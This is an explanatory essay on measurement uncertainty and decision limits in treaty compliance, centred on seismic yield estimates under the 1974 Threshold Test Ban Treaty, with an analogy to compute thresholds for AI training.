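# Measurement uncertainty and compliance with numerical limits, from nuclear test yields to AI training compute

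## How a limit, a measurement and a verdict relate

Many laws and treaties limit some quantity, such as the speed of a car or the mercury in waste water. Authorities enforce these limits by measuring, and every measurement has some error, so a reading close to the limit may make a compliant party look like a violator, or the reverse. Someone therefore has to decide how far over the limit a reading must be to count as a violation, and whether the accuser or the accused bears the burden of proof. Metrology, the science of measurement, has established rules for this. Arms controllers faced the same problem with poorer data and more suspicion, and anyone who wants to limit the computing power used to train AI models will face it too.

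The main historical case is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It bans underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy that a nuclear explosion releases, and a kiloton (kt) is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The limit is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Edward Ifft, who was deputy to the chief US negotiator, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the figure was a compromise, settled at the summit meeting, after the State Department wanted a lower number and the Defense Department a higher one. Both governments said they would respect the limit from 31 March 1976, although the treaty entered into force only in December 1990. Between those dates, the United States judged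 Soviet yields mainly from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union, and the two governments disagreed about what could be concluded from them.

A cap on training compute would be a limit of the same form. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 3.5 by 7.1. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) uses the term only for the training phase, which excludes the operations a finished model needs to answer its users.

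Regulators use compute as a rough sign of a model's capability mainly because it lets them identify models of concern easily and early, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains. The EU's AI Act applies closer scrutiny to models at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sketches a hard ceiling that would rule out any training run above 10^27 FLOP. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) found that most makers of well-known commercial models had not published their compute figures, so outsiders have to estimate them.

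FLOP and FLOPS are easily confused. FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOPS (or FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed in operations per second. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists thresholds for models in operations per second, though the figures are totals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two, with limits of 10^20 FLOPS for a computing cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a training run. A 10^20 FLOPS cluster running at full speed would reach the training limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

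### Random error and bias

Random error changes unpredictably from one measurement to the next. Bias, or systematic error, pushes every measurement in the same direction, as with a kitchen scale that reads 20 grams when empty. Averaging many readings reduces the random error but not the bias. Removing a bias requires finding its size, usually by calibration, which means measuring something whose true value is already known. In the test-ban dispute, the most important bias came from the rock beneath the test sites.

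Lamb (1988) argues in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* that every method of estimating yield is subject to both random error and bias, and that what matters is how large they are. Lamb was rejecting a claim made in the 1980s by some advocates of hydrodynamic methods, which estimate yield from the shock wave close to the explosion, that these methods ruled out bias.

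### Why the error is a factor

The error in a yield estimate is better given as a factor than as plus or minus a fixed amount, which is the natural form for a car's speed. Seismologists estimate yield from the body-wave magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of the waves, using a straight-line relation between magnitude and the logarithm of the yield. If the magnitude rises by *b* each time the yield rises tenfold, then a magnitude that is too high by *e* gives a yield that is too high by a factor of 10^(*e*/*b*). The factor is the same for a 20 kt test and a 150 kt test. Errors in training compute can also multiply, because an outside estimate may be the product of the number of chips, their running time and their working speed. If each of these is 20% too high, the product is 73% too high.

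The factor of uncertainty is a number F such that the true value lies between the estimate divided by F and the estimate multiplied by F, at a stated confidence. Lamb reports that the US State Department put F at about two, at 95% confidence, for Soviet tests near 150 kt. About 95 of every hundred estimates of a 150 kt explosion would then fall between 75 and 300 kt. This range extends 75 kt below the true value and 150 kt above it, but it is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale because its ends are half and twice the true value.

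The usual model treats the logarithm of the estimate as the logarithm of the true yield plus a random error, and gives that error a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. This is the log-normal error model. In a normal distribution 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation of the error is

σ = ln F / 1.96, which for F = 2 is 0.693 / 1.96 = 0.354.

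Most estimates are much closer to the true yield than the factor of two suggests. For a 150 kt test, half of them fall between 118 and 190 kt. A factor means little without its confidence level, because a factor of two at 90% confidence describes the same precision as a factor of about 2.3 at 95%. The bell curve is used for convenience and fits the middle of the distribution better than its far ends, so very small probabilities calculated from it are not very reliable.

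Lamb uses the model to show how risky cheating would be. A 300 kt test has one chance in 40 of producing an estimate of 150 kt or less, and the chance that two such tests both do so is one in 1,600. The second figure is the square of the first, which is correct only if the two errors are independent. If part of the factor-of-two uncertainty comes from an unknown bias at the test site, both estimates share that bias, and the chance that both come out low is higher than one in 1,600.

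### Operating margin, tolerance and decision limit

Arguments about limits often confuse three different margins. One is the operating margin, which the actor subject to the limit leaves below it. According to Ifft, even the testers could not predict or measure yields precisely, so a weapons laboratory that wants to stay under 150 kt has to aim lower. A device with a design yield (the yield its designers expect) of 125 kt can exceed that yield by a fifth and still comply.

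A tolerance is an actual excess over the limit that the parties agree not to treat as a violation. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union had an understanding that they would not treat slight, unintended breaches as violations.

The decision limit is the measured value above which the accuser declares a violation. It is used because the measurement may be wrong, and it does not change what the treaty allows. A state that tests at 170 kt has exceeded the treaty limit even if nobody can show it.

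Suppose a device with a design yield of 140 kt is tested under a 150 kt limit. It explodes with 155 kt, and seismologists on the other side estimate 190 kt. The operating margin of 10 kt was 5 kt too small, though a tolerance for slight breaches might well cover the excess. If the other side has set its decision limit at 250 kt, it makes no accusation, with or without the tolerance. It would be a mistake for a government to treat 250 kt as permitted, because if it tested at that yield, about half of the estimates would exceed the decision limit.

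### Decision rules in metrology

Laboratories and inspectors share a guide to these choices, JCGM 106, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). A joint committee of international measurement bodies wrote it, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes it. In the guide, the legal limit is the "tolerance limit", though "tolerance" here does not mean an agreed excess. The decision limit is the "acceptance limit", and the gap between the two is a "guard band". A missed violation is a "false acceptance", and a false accusation is a "false rejection".

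The most basic rule is simple acceptance, which sets the decision limit at the legal limit. It is also called "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of wrong decisions. When a reading is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%, whether the verdict is pass or fail. People accept this risk where the instruments are good. In one example from the OIML guide, on checking measuring instruments, the uncertainty (taken as two standard deviations) may be at most a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed.

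Guarded acceptance moves the decision limit inside the legal limit, so that an item passes only if it is clearly within the legal limit. With a guard band two standard deviations wide, a common choice, the chance of passing an item that is outside the legal limit is at most 2.3%. Guarded rejection moves the decision limit outside the legal limit, for cases where an authority wants clear evidence before it acts against someone.

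The guide's example of guarded rejection is a speeding ticket. A police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, the speed limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was over it. The decision limit is therefore 3.09 standard deviations above the speed limit, at about 107 km/h. In a second example, a laboratory screens farm animals for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally, against a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. Here 95% confidence is enough, and the decision limit is 2.37 micrograms per litre. Requiring more confidence for the ticket makes sense because it may take the driver to court, while a suspect sample only leads to a confirmation test.

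Moving the decision limit in either direction makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. Only a better measurement makes both rarer. The OIML guide explains how to calculate the risk of each error, but treats the choice of decision limit as a business or policy matter.

### One test, worked through

This example uses the factor of two at 95% confidence, so σ = 0.354, and assumes no bias. Under simple acceptance, the accuser objects whenever the estimate exceeds 150 kt. If a test's yield is exactly 150 kt, half of all estimates will be above the limit, so half of such tests lead to a false accusation.

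Suppose the accuser will accept a false accusation in only 5% of tests at the limit. The decision limit follows in four steps:

1. In a normal distribution, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre.
2. On the logarithmic scale that distance is 1.645 × 0.354 = 0.582.
3. Turned back into a factor, it is e^0.582 = 1.79.
4. The decision limit is 150 × 1.79, or about 268 kt.

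With a decision limit of 268 kt, some violations go undetected. For a 200 kt test, the decision limit lies ln(268/200) = 0.29 above the true value on the logarithmic scale, or 0.83 standard deviations. An estimate lands that high only about 20% of the time, so the accuser misses about four out of five such tests. For a 300 kt test, the decision limit lies 0.31 standard deviations below the true value, and the accuser detects about 62% of such tests.

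Smaller factors change the picture a good deal. Lamb gives 1.5 to 1.6 for the best seismic methods of his day without calibration of the Soviet test site, and 1.3 with it. The same four steps then give:

| Factor of uncertainty (95%) | Decision limit | 200 kt test caught | 300 kt test caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 268 kt | 20% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 211 kt | 40% | 96% |
| 1.3 | 187 kt | 69% | over 99% |

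The 5% false-accusation rate applies to a state that tests right at the limit. A state that keeps an operating margin and tests at 125 kt would face a false accusation in about 1.5% of its tests, given the factor-of-two uncertainty. If the method overestimates yields by a fifth and nobody has noticed, the rate for tests at the limit rises from 5% to about 13%. The OIML guide assumes that the people measuring have corrected for every significant bias they know of, and a guard band calculated for random error offers little protection against a bias they have missed.

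### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and therefore who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. In many legal systems, a civil claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Both have a counterpart in the choice of decision limit. Guarded rejection puts the burden on the accuser, who needs an estimate above 268 kt to show a violation at the 5% level. Guarded acceptance puts it on the tester, who needs an estimate below 150 / 1.79, or about 84 kt, to show compliance at the same level. An estimate between 84 and 268 kt proves neither case, so the outcome depends only on who bears the burden. Ifft writes that scientists could not refute the charges of Soviet cheating because the data could support an estimate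 on either side of 150 kt. This counts against the Soviet Union only if the burden of proof was on the accused.

The standard of proof is harder to translate, because a 5% rate of false accusation does not make an accuser 95% sure of each accusation. That certainty also depends on how common violations are. The OIML guide accounts for this using Bayes' theorem, which combines prior knowledge with the measurement result. Suppose there are 1,000 tests, 900 of them at exactly 150 kt and 100 at 300 kt, and the decision limit is 268 kt. The lawful tests produce 45 accusations and the unlawful ones about 62, so only 58% of the accusations are correct. That is enough for "more likely than not" but far below "beyond reasonable doubt". An accuser who needs more certainty can raise the decision limit and miss more violations, or look for other kinds of evidence, such as the tester's own records.

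## The 1974–76 understanding on slight, unintended breaches

Before they signed the TTBT, the United States and the Soviet Union both knew that some tests would exceed the limit by accident. Between 1974 and 1976 they worked out an understanding, which Ifft calls "rather remarkable", that excused one or two slight breaches a year. The negotiators never agreed how large the excess could be.

### How the negotiators reached it

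The Soviet side raised the idea of a "mistakes" understanding in the spring of 1974, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history published by the Federation of American Scientists. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) told the agencies on 10 June that President Nixon could accept a provision for "no more than two unintended and slight breaches of the threshold per year". The two countries had not yet agreed on the threshold, and the US position was only that it must be at least 100 kt.

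The same memorandum instructed the negotiators to oppose a Soviet proposal for a quota of tests between a lower and an upper threshold. A quota would have let each side deliberately fire a few tests above the lower limit. An allowance of two breaches a year differs from this mainly in requiring that the breaches be unintended. A government that aimed at 160 kt twice a year would in effect be using the quota Nixon had refused, and a seismologist abroad could not tell that the breaches were deliberate.

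The treaty that the two leaders signed in July did not include the allowance. In October 1974 Walter Stoessel, the US ambassador in Moscow and chief negotiator, reached an oral understanding with the Soviets on the meaning of "unintended and slight". He probably did so in the first round of talks on a companion treaty about peaceful nuclear explosions. Those talks opened in Moscow on 7 October, according to the Ford Presidential Library's *Treaty on Underground Explosions for Peaceful Purposes (PNEs)* (1976), a White House fact sheet.

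Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), did not hear of the understanding for more than a year. Iklé (1976), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, complained that as far as he knew, nobody had also shown it to the Verification Panel, the interagency committee that studied how to check arms agreements. He called the understanding "too loose" and wrote that it could make compliance hard to monitor and that the Senate might well attack it. He wanted considerably tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them, preferably before the Moscow talks ended.

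Iklé got only part of this. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, sent Stoessel back to the Soviets to confirm the terms and warn them that the whole understanding would become public when the Senate considered the treaty. But he told Stoessel not to commit the United States to any particular size of permissible breach.

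The final text has four elements:

- Both parties will make every effort to comply fully with the treaty.
- Nobody can predict the yield of a test exactly, so slight, unintended breaches of the 150 kt threshold may occur.
- One or two such breaches a year would not count as a violation.
- They would still be a cause for concern, and either party could ask for consultations about them.

The United States added its own warning that it would review each breach carefully to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to get around the treaty. FAS reports that the understanding went to the Senate with the treaty papers on 29 July 1976.

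### What it excused, and what it left out

To be excused, a breach had to be slight and unintended, and there could be no more than two in a year. Only the last condition is numerical, and it is unclear from the text whether a third slight, unintended breach would be a violation or just a reason for more serious consultations.

The understanding also covers only the tester's error in predicting a yield, not the other side's error in measuring one. It applies if a device yields 158 kt when its designers expected 145 kt. If a device yields 140 kt and foreign seismologists estimate 200 kt, no breach has occurred, but the other side does not know that, and the text sets no decision limit.

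This gap mattered a great deal with the instruments of the day. Suppose the Soviet Union fires ten tests a year at 140 kt, and the United States estimates their yields with a factor of uncertainty of two (at 95% confidence, with no bias). About 42% of the estimates, or roughly four a year, will be above 150 kt even though every test is below it. If the United States treats each high estimate as a breach, the allowance of one or two is soon used up.

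Estimates this rough could not separate slight breaches from serious ones either. A test of 155 kt, which almost anyone would call a slight breach, has a 24% chance of producing an estimate above 200 kt. A test of 250 kt has a 12% chance of producing one below 165 kt. Only the tester, with instruments at the site, could know which kind of breach had occurred, and the other side could learn this only through consultations.

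At the hearings printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977), Under Secretary of State Philip Habib testified that the United States could not be absolutely certain whether a Soviet test near 150 kt was at or below the limit. He added that, allowing for the uncertainties, the weight of the evidence supported the judgement that the Soviet Union had respected the threshold over the previous 15 months. "Weight of the evidence" is a standard of proof, but Habib gave no decision limit to go with it, and the later US protests over particular Soviet tests were not based on an agreed limit either.

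### Design yield or actual yield?

The treaty bans any test "having a yield exceeding" 150 kt, which in ordinary English means the yield the explosion actually produces. Scowcroft, however, announced that the United States would not distinguish between "actual" and "design" yield in interpreting the treaty, and would continue testing at design yields of up to 150 kt.

If the treaty limits the design yield, a device designed for 150 kt complies whatever its actual yield, and the tester could settle any dispute with its own design records. If the treaty limits the actual yield, a test designed for exactly 150 kt has about an even chance of breaching it. The understanding calls an accidental excess a breach, so it only makes sense if the limit applies to the actual yield. By not distinguishing between the two, the Ford administration could keep the larger designs and rely on the understanding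 when a test exceeded the limit.

The administration saw a problem with this. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 319* (1976), issued on 2 March, reported that Ford had approved the testing policy in principle but had asked for measures to make yields above the threshold less likely when laboratories tested 150 kt designs. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 343* (1976), issued on 30 December, introduced new procedures for the same purpose but does not describe them. The procedures still applied to devices with design yields "at or near this limit".

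In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)*, Paul Warnke (1977), director of ACDA under President Carter, called the policy "defective" because it allowed tests with an unacceptably high risk of violating the treaty. The weapons programme proposed for the second half of fiscal 1977 included two tests near the limit, Reblochon and Scantling, and Warnke asked the White House to put off a decision on both until it had reviewed the policy. He preferred a rule that a device's maximum credible yield, the highest that its designers could reasonably expect from it, should be no greater than 150 kt.

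### How far below the limit a tester has to aim

How much yield designers would have had to give up under the Warnke rule depends on how well they could predict yields. Suppose that actual yields follow a bell curve around the design yield, with a standard deviation of 10%. A test designed for the 150 kt limit then has a standard deviation of 15 kt, and half of all such tests exceed the limit. Half would still exceed it if the standard deviation were 20%. Better prediction makes the overshoots smaller but not less frequent, as long as designers aim at the limit.

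To make them rarer, the laboratory has to keep an operating margin. For a 5% risk the margin is again 1.645 standard deviations. If *s* is the standard deviation as a fraction of the design yield *D*, the design yield that leaves a 5% risk satisfies

*D* × (1 + 1.645*s*) = 150 kt.

For *s* = 0.10, this gives *D* = 150 / 1.1645, or about 129 kt. For *s* = 0.20, it gives 150 / 1.329, or about 113 kt. A maximum credible yield requires a stricter figure, which Warnke's memorandum does not give. If "credible" means having at least a one-in-a-thousand chance, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 3.09.

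| Prediction error (one standard deviation) | 150 kt design exceeds 150 kt | 150 kt design exceeds 165 kt | Design yield for a 5% risk | Design yield for a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 16% | 129 kt | 115 kt |
| 20% | 50% | 31% | 113 kt | 93 kt |

If the errors are multiplicative, as in seismic estimates, the design yields for a 5% risk are slightly lower, about 127 and 108 kt.

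The allowance was for breaches per year, so the number of tests near the limit matters too. The programme that Warnke criticised had two such tests in half a year. Suppose a country fires four a year, each with a design yield of 150 kt and an independent error. On average two will exceed the limit, which is the most that the understanding excuses. In 5 years out of 16, three or four will exceed it. If the country instead designs each test to have a 5% risk of exceeding the limit, it will have more than two breaches in only about one year in 2,000. The assumption of independence is generous, because four tests of closely related devices may all share one mistake in the designers' calculations.

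Little published evidence shows how accurately the laboratories predicted yields. The United States has given most yields since March 1976 only as ranges, such as 20 to 150 kt, so outsiders cannot compare predictions with results. The 10% and 20% above are therefore illustrations. The best-known errors date from 1954, when the United States was testing its first generation of thermonuclear weapons in the Pacific. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, reported in *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989) that the designers of the Bravo test expected about 6,000 kt and got 15,000. Yankee, a later test in the same series, was predicted to yield 9,500 kt and yielded 13,500, according to the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*.

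These are poor guides to the weapons of the 1970s, which came after two more decades of testing, but they show how an error can fall outside the model. With a 20% standard deviation, Yankee's excess of 42% is unusual but possible, with a probability of a little under one in 50. Bravo's excess of 150% is more than seven standard deviations out, which is practically impossible under a bell curve. For a new kind of device, it would be unsafe to calculate a maximum credible yield from the scatter of familiar designs. The estimate would have to be based on an analysis of what the designers might have got wrong.

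### The Pentagon's answer

Defense Secretary Harold Brown rejected the request for delay. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown* (Brown, 1977), he maintained that the existing policy correctly reflected US obligations under the treaty. Officials could already review each test near 150 kt again before giving final authority to fire it. In his view, postponing tests because of revisions that nobody had yet worked out would amount to accepting a threshold lower than both the agreed one and the one the Soviet Union was observing.

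The table partly supports Brown's complaint. If prediction errors were around 20%, a one-in-a-thousand rule would have stopped the United States from testing any design above 93 kt, even though the treaty permits 150 kt. Washington could not check whether Soviet designers were keeping a similar margin. But Warnke had the better argument about what the treaty meant. If the limit applies to actual yields, obeying it requires an operating margin, and the Soviet Union was obliged to keep the same one. A final review would have done little about the risk Warnke had identified, because a 150 kt design is just as likely to exceed 150 kt after a review unless the reviewers cancel the test or order a smaller device.

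It is unclear how Carter ruled on Reblochon and Scantling, or whether he ever adopted the stricter rule. When ACDA commented later in 1977 on the next year's programme, Keeny (1977), in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, objected only to the number of tests. He was content with 25, about as many as in each of the two previous years, and did not mention design yields. The White House may have met ACDA's concern by then, or the agency may have dropped it.

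The disagreement did not show in public. Warnke told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July 1977 that the United States had certainly observed the 150 kt limit. Three decades later, Ifft wrote that it was unclear how often the United States had exceeded it by accident. Both statements can be true, because a country can go slightly over 150 kt once or twice a year and still be in compliance under the understanding.

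### Whether the understanding outlived the 1990 protocols

The tolerance still applied in 1989, when *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* listed it among the rules for US tests. In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification protocols to replace the originals. It is unclear whether the understanding carried over. One reason to think it did is that the 150 kt limit stayed the same and yields were no easier to predict. But the understanding had begun as an oral agreement, and its written form was in the papers Ford's administration sent to the Senate in 1976, not in the treaty or its protocols.

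The new protocols reduced the problem that the understanding had ignored. According to FAS, they allowed each side to measure the shock wave close to the other's explosion when the planned yield was above 50 kt, and to inspect the test site when it was above 35 kt. The planned, or design, yield thus decided how closely a test would be monitored. The tolerance had little time left to apply, because Gorbachev halted Soviet testing in 1991 and the United States stopped in 1992. By then, according to Ifft, Soviet teams had monitored two American tests under the new rules, and American teams had monitored none in the Soviet Union.

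### Should "slight" have had a number?

Scowcroft gave no reason for his instruction to Stoessel, but there is a good case for it. A published tolerance tends to become the working limit. If the two sides had defined "slight" as up to 10% over the limit, or 165 kt, a laboratory could have designed for a 5% risk of exceeding 165 kt instead of 150. With a prediction error of 10%, its design yield would have risen from 129 to 142 kt, using most of the tolerance for bigger weapons. It is safer for a side to stay well below the limit when it does not know how much excess the other will forgive.

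Leaving the tolerance undefined also lets each side judge the pattern of breaches. Two breaches of 160 kt every year for five years would satisfy any rule about size and number, but ten such accidents in a row would look suspicious. The US warning about a "general attempt" to exceed the treaty was aimed at this kind of case. But a Soviet laboratory that followed the American policy of the time, with four 150 kt designs a year, would also have averaged two breaches a year. American reviewers might have taken that for cheating, even though their own government considered the policy lawful.

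Iklé wanted tighter criteria because a vague rule is hard to enforce, and the case against Scowcroft is strong on this point. If a test yields 170 kt, the tester can call the excess slight and the accuser can call it serious, and neither is wrong, because the two governments never agreed on what "slight" means. Consultations do not help much without a common standard. The same problem arises within a government, where an official who wants good relations can excuse almost any excess as slight, while one who distrusts the treaty can call the same excess a violation. The Senate also had to consider a tolerance without knowing its size.

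On balance, Iklé was right that the treaty needed a number, but a number for the error in seismic estimates would have been more useful than one for "slight". Defining "slight" would have helped the testers plan their margins, since they could measure their own yields at close range. It would have made little difference to a government judging another country's tests from thousands of kilometres away. With a factor of uncertainty of two, a tolerance of 10% would have raised the decision limit only from 268 to about 295 kt. Nearly all of the gap between 150 and 295 kt comes from the error in the seismic estimates, on which the two governments had agreed nothing.

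## Why seismic estimates overstated Soviet yields

American estimates of Soviet yields contained random error, which a decision limit can allow for, but they were also biased upward. Seismologists had learned to estimate yield from magnitude mainly using tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is cooler and weakens the waves less, so a formula based on Nevada tests made Soviet tests look about three times as large as they were. Researchers demonstrated this bias in the early 1970s, but they were still arguing about its size in the late 1980s.

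### From ground motion to magnitude to yield

The United States usually worked from recordings made more than 2,000 km from the explosion. At that distance the first signal to arrive is the P wave, a compression wave that has travelled through the Earth's interior. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) describes how analysts turn it into a magnitude. They measure the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, *A*, in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and the length of one cycle of the wave, *T*, which is usually between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. The body-wave magnitude is then

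mb = log(*A*/*T*) + *B*,

where *B* corrects for the distance the wave has travelled. The logarithm is to base ten, so doubling the ground motion adds 0.3 to the magnitude.

A single station's reading can be far off because the rock beneath the station may amplify the waves. Individual readings typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Correcting each station for its usual deviation from the others reduces the standard deviation to between 0.1 and 0.15 units, and averaging over many stations gives a more precise estimate.

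Turning the magnitude into a yield requires other tests whose yields are already known. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a formula that sums up years of work by other seismologists:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. For a test with a magnitude of 6.1, the yield follows in three steps:

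1. Subtract the constant: 6.1 − 4.45 = 1.65.
2. Divide by the slope: 1.65 / 0.75 = 2.2.
3. Raise ten to that power: 10^2.2, or about 158 kt.

Now suppose the analyst has only a formula from a site where the same yield produces a magnitude 0.35 lower. The constant is then 4.10, the second step gives 2.67, and the estimated yield is about 464 kt. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, at any measured magnitude.

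Actual Nevada formulas give much the same answer. Khalturin and colleagues quote the formula mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, which converts a magnitude of 6.1 to a yield of 491 kt. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) uses another, which gives 473 kt.

Converting ground motion to yield also magnifies errors, because the slope of magnitude against the logarithm of yield is less than one. A difference of 0.35 magnitude units is a factor of 2.2 in ground motion but 2.9 in yield. Even a difference of 0.1 units, which is small in earthquake seismology, changes the estimated yield by 36%.

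### The hot rock under Nevada

P waves traveling to distant stations first pass down through the upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust. This layer is unusually hot under Nevada and many other regions where the crust has moved recently in geological terms. Hot rock absorbs more of the waves' energy, so less reaches the stations. The mantle under the Soviet test sites is cool, so most of the energy gets through.

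American formulas also drew on French tests in the Sahara, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Those tests did not help much, because geophysicists think the mantle under the French site in Algeria is hot as well. The early formulas used one straight line for all explosions in granite, wherever they took place, and the available data could not easily show that this was wrong.

Evidence for a hot mantle also comes from measurements that do not involve explosions. Geophysicists have found high heat flow and unusual electrical conductivity across much of the western United States. Earthquake waves travel more slowly there, and shear waves, which are very sensitive to temperature, are weak.

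A second difference is the rock around the explosive. Sykes (1991) notes in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* that most American tests took place in softer rock than that of the Soviet site. Sykes puts the bias at 0.3 to 0.4 units for tests in the same type of rock, and at about 0.4 to 0.5 for the tests the two countries actually carried out.

An early sign of the bias appeared in 1960, well before anyone could explain it. Soviet negotiators reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive, fired underground in Kyrgyzstan, had produced seismic waves like those of a 5 kt nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this because the Soviets supplied no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet claim understandable given what seismologists now know about the two sites.

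### Why averaging does not help

Averaging readings from more stations reduces random error but not a bias that all the readings share. Sykes recalculated the magnitudes of Soviet tests using 80 to 100 stations for the larger ones, and aimed for a standard error of 0.015 to 0.03 units. That corresponds to an error of only 9 to 19% in yield at 95% confidence. But the waves recorded at all these stations had first passed through the cool mantle under Kazakhstan. If the analyst applies a Nevada formula, the average is too high by the same 0.35 units as each reading.

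Averaging over many tests fails for the same reason. Suppose the Soviet Union fires 25 tests of exactly 150 kt, and the random error of each estimate has a factor of uncertainty of 1.5. An analyst using the uncorrected formula gets an average of about 439 kt. Averaging 25 independent errors divides their standard deviation by five, which reduces the factor of uncertainty for the average to 1.08. The 95% range is then about 405 to 476 kt, so the analyst would be very confident in an estimate almost three times the true yield.

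Combining different types of wave has the same limitation. For tests in Nevada, the Office of Technology Assessment gives factors of uncertainty of 1.45 for P waves, 1.74 for Lg waves (which travel through the crust) and 2.13 for a measure based on surface waves. Because their random errors are independent, a weighted average of the three has a lower factor of 1.33. At the Soviet site, most seismologists expected the factor for the same average to fall only to 1.5 to 1.6, because the uncertainty about the bias would remain.

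A wrong bias correction can harm a decision rule more than large random scatter does. The table assumes a true bias of 0.35 units and an accuser who uses the decision limit of 268 kt, which allows for random error of a factor of two and a 5% rate of false accusation.

| Correction applied (magnitude units) | Yield estimated from magnitude 6.1 | 150 kt tests that draw a false accusation |
|---|---|---|
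| None | 464 kt | 92% |
| 0.20 | 251 kt | 37% |
| 0.35 | 158 kt | 5% |
| 0.45 | 117 kt | under 1% |

Correcting too much is also harmful. With a correction of 0.45, estimates for a 200 kt test would average about 147 kt, and the accuser would miss nearly all violations of that size.

### Surface waves as a check

Seismologists could look for the bias by comparing P waves with waves that avoid the hot mantle. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface, and those with a period of about 20 seconds lose little energy to the mantle's heat. If a Nevada test and a Soviet test produce equal Rayleigh waves but the Soviet P wave is stronger, the P wave's path probably explains the difference. Such comparisons showed a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the sites, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

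Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, used this to estimate the yields of the larger Soviet weapons tests from 1976 to 1982, measuring both short-period and long-period waves. For some of the tests in eastern Kazakhstan, they calculated the yield from surface waves alone, then used these yields to calibrate a body-wave formula for the other tests at that site. The estimates for the seven largest explosions were nearly identical, at close to 150 kt. Those who suspected cheating had claimed yields of 260 to 800 kt, according to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*.

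Surface waves can also give misleading yields, because an explosion can release natural stress in the surrounding rock, like a small earthquake. The waves from this release mix with those from the explosion. At the Soviet site they tend to reduce the surface-wave magnitude, so a yield calculated from it may be too low, which would make the bias in the P waves appear larger than it is. This was a serious objection to relying on surface waves, since the error could have made violations look like lawful tests.

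Sykes and Cifuentes dealt with stress release by using only tests that had released little or no stress. Stress release also produces Love waves, which shake the ground from side to side. A perfectly symmetrical explosion would not generate them, so their strength shows how much stress a test has released. In the later study, Sykes used the ratio of Love to Rayleigh waves to correct tests with small or moderate stress release, and left out those where the ratio was 0.6 or more. Evernden and Marsh thought the problem had largely gone away, and wrote that they saw no evidence of serious distortion in the large tests. But Sykes still found a correction worthwhile in 1991, and regarded surface waves as less precise than P or Lg waves.

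Evernden and Marsh took the magnitudes that Sykes and Cifuentes had published for 33 Soviet explosions and calculated each yield twice, once from surface waves and once from P waves with the Nevada formula. The P-wave yields were three to four times higher. They then tried several corrections to make the two sets agree. A correction of 0.2 was too small, 0.35 worked for the tests on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and 0.45 worked for those near Semipalatinsk.

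A second method, which did not use surface waves, also gave a bias of 0.45. P waves lose energy and travel more slowly in hot rock, so a late arrival is a sign that the wave has weakened. Evernden had already made this estimate, with an error of 0.02, from decades of Soviet bulletins listing arrival times at a station in Semipalatinsk. A third method, which infers the energy loss from the mix of frequencies in the wave, gave about 0.35, though Evernden and Marsh thought that it could be off by 0.1.

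Even with a correction of 0.45 magnitude units, the estimated yields of the largest Soviet tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kt and ranged from 155 to 195 kt. Scatter is a poor explanation for an average this far above the 150 kt limit, because Evernden and Marsh put the standard deviation of the average at only 5 to 10 kt. They expected the cause to lie in seismological details, but admitted that nobody had demonstrated this. With their formula, a further bias of only 0.05 magnitude units would make a 150 kt test appear to be 175 kt. Seismology at this stage could rule out tests of 400 kt, but not regular testing somewhat above the limit.

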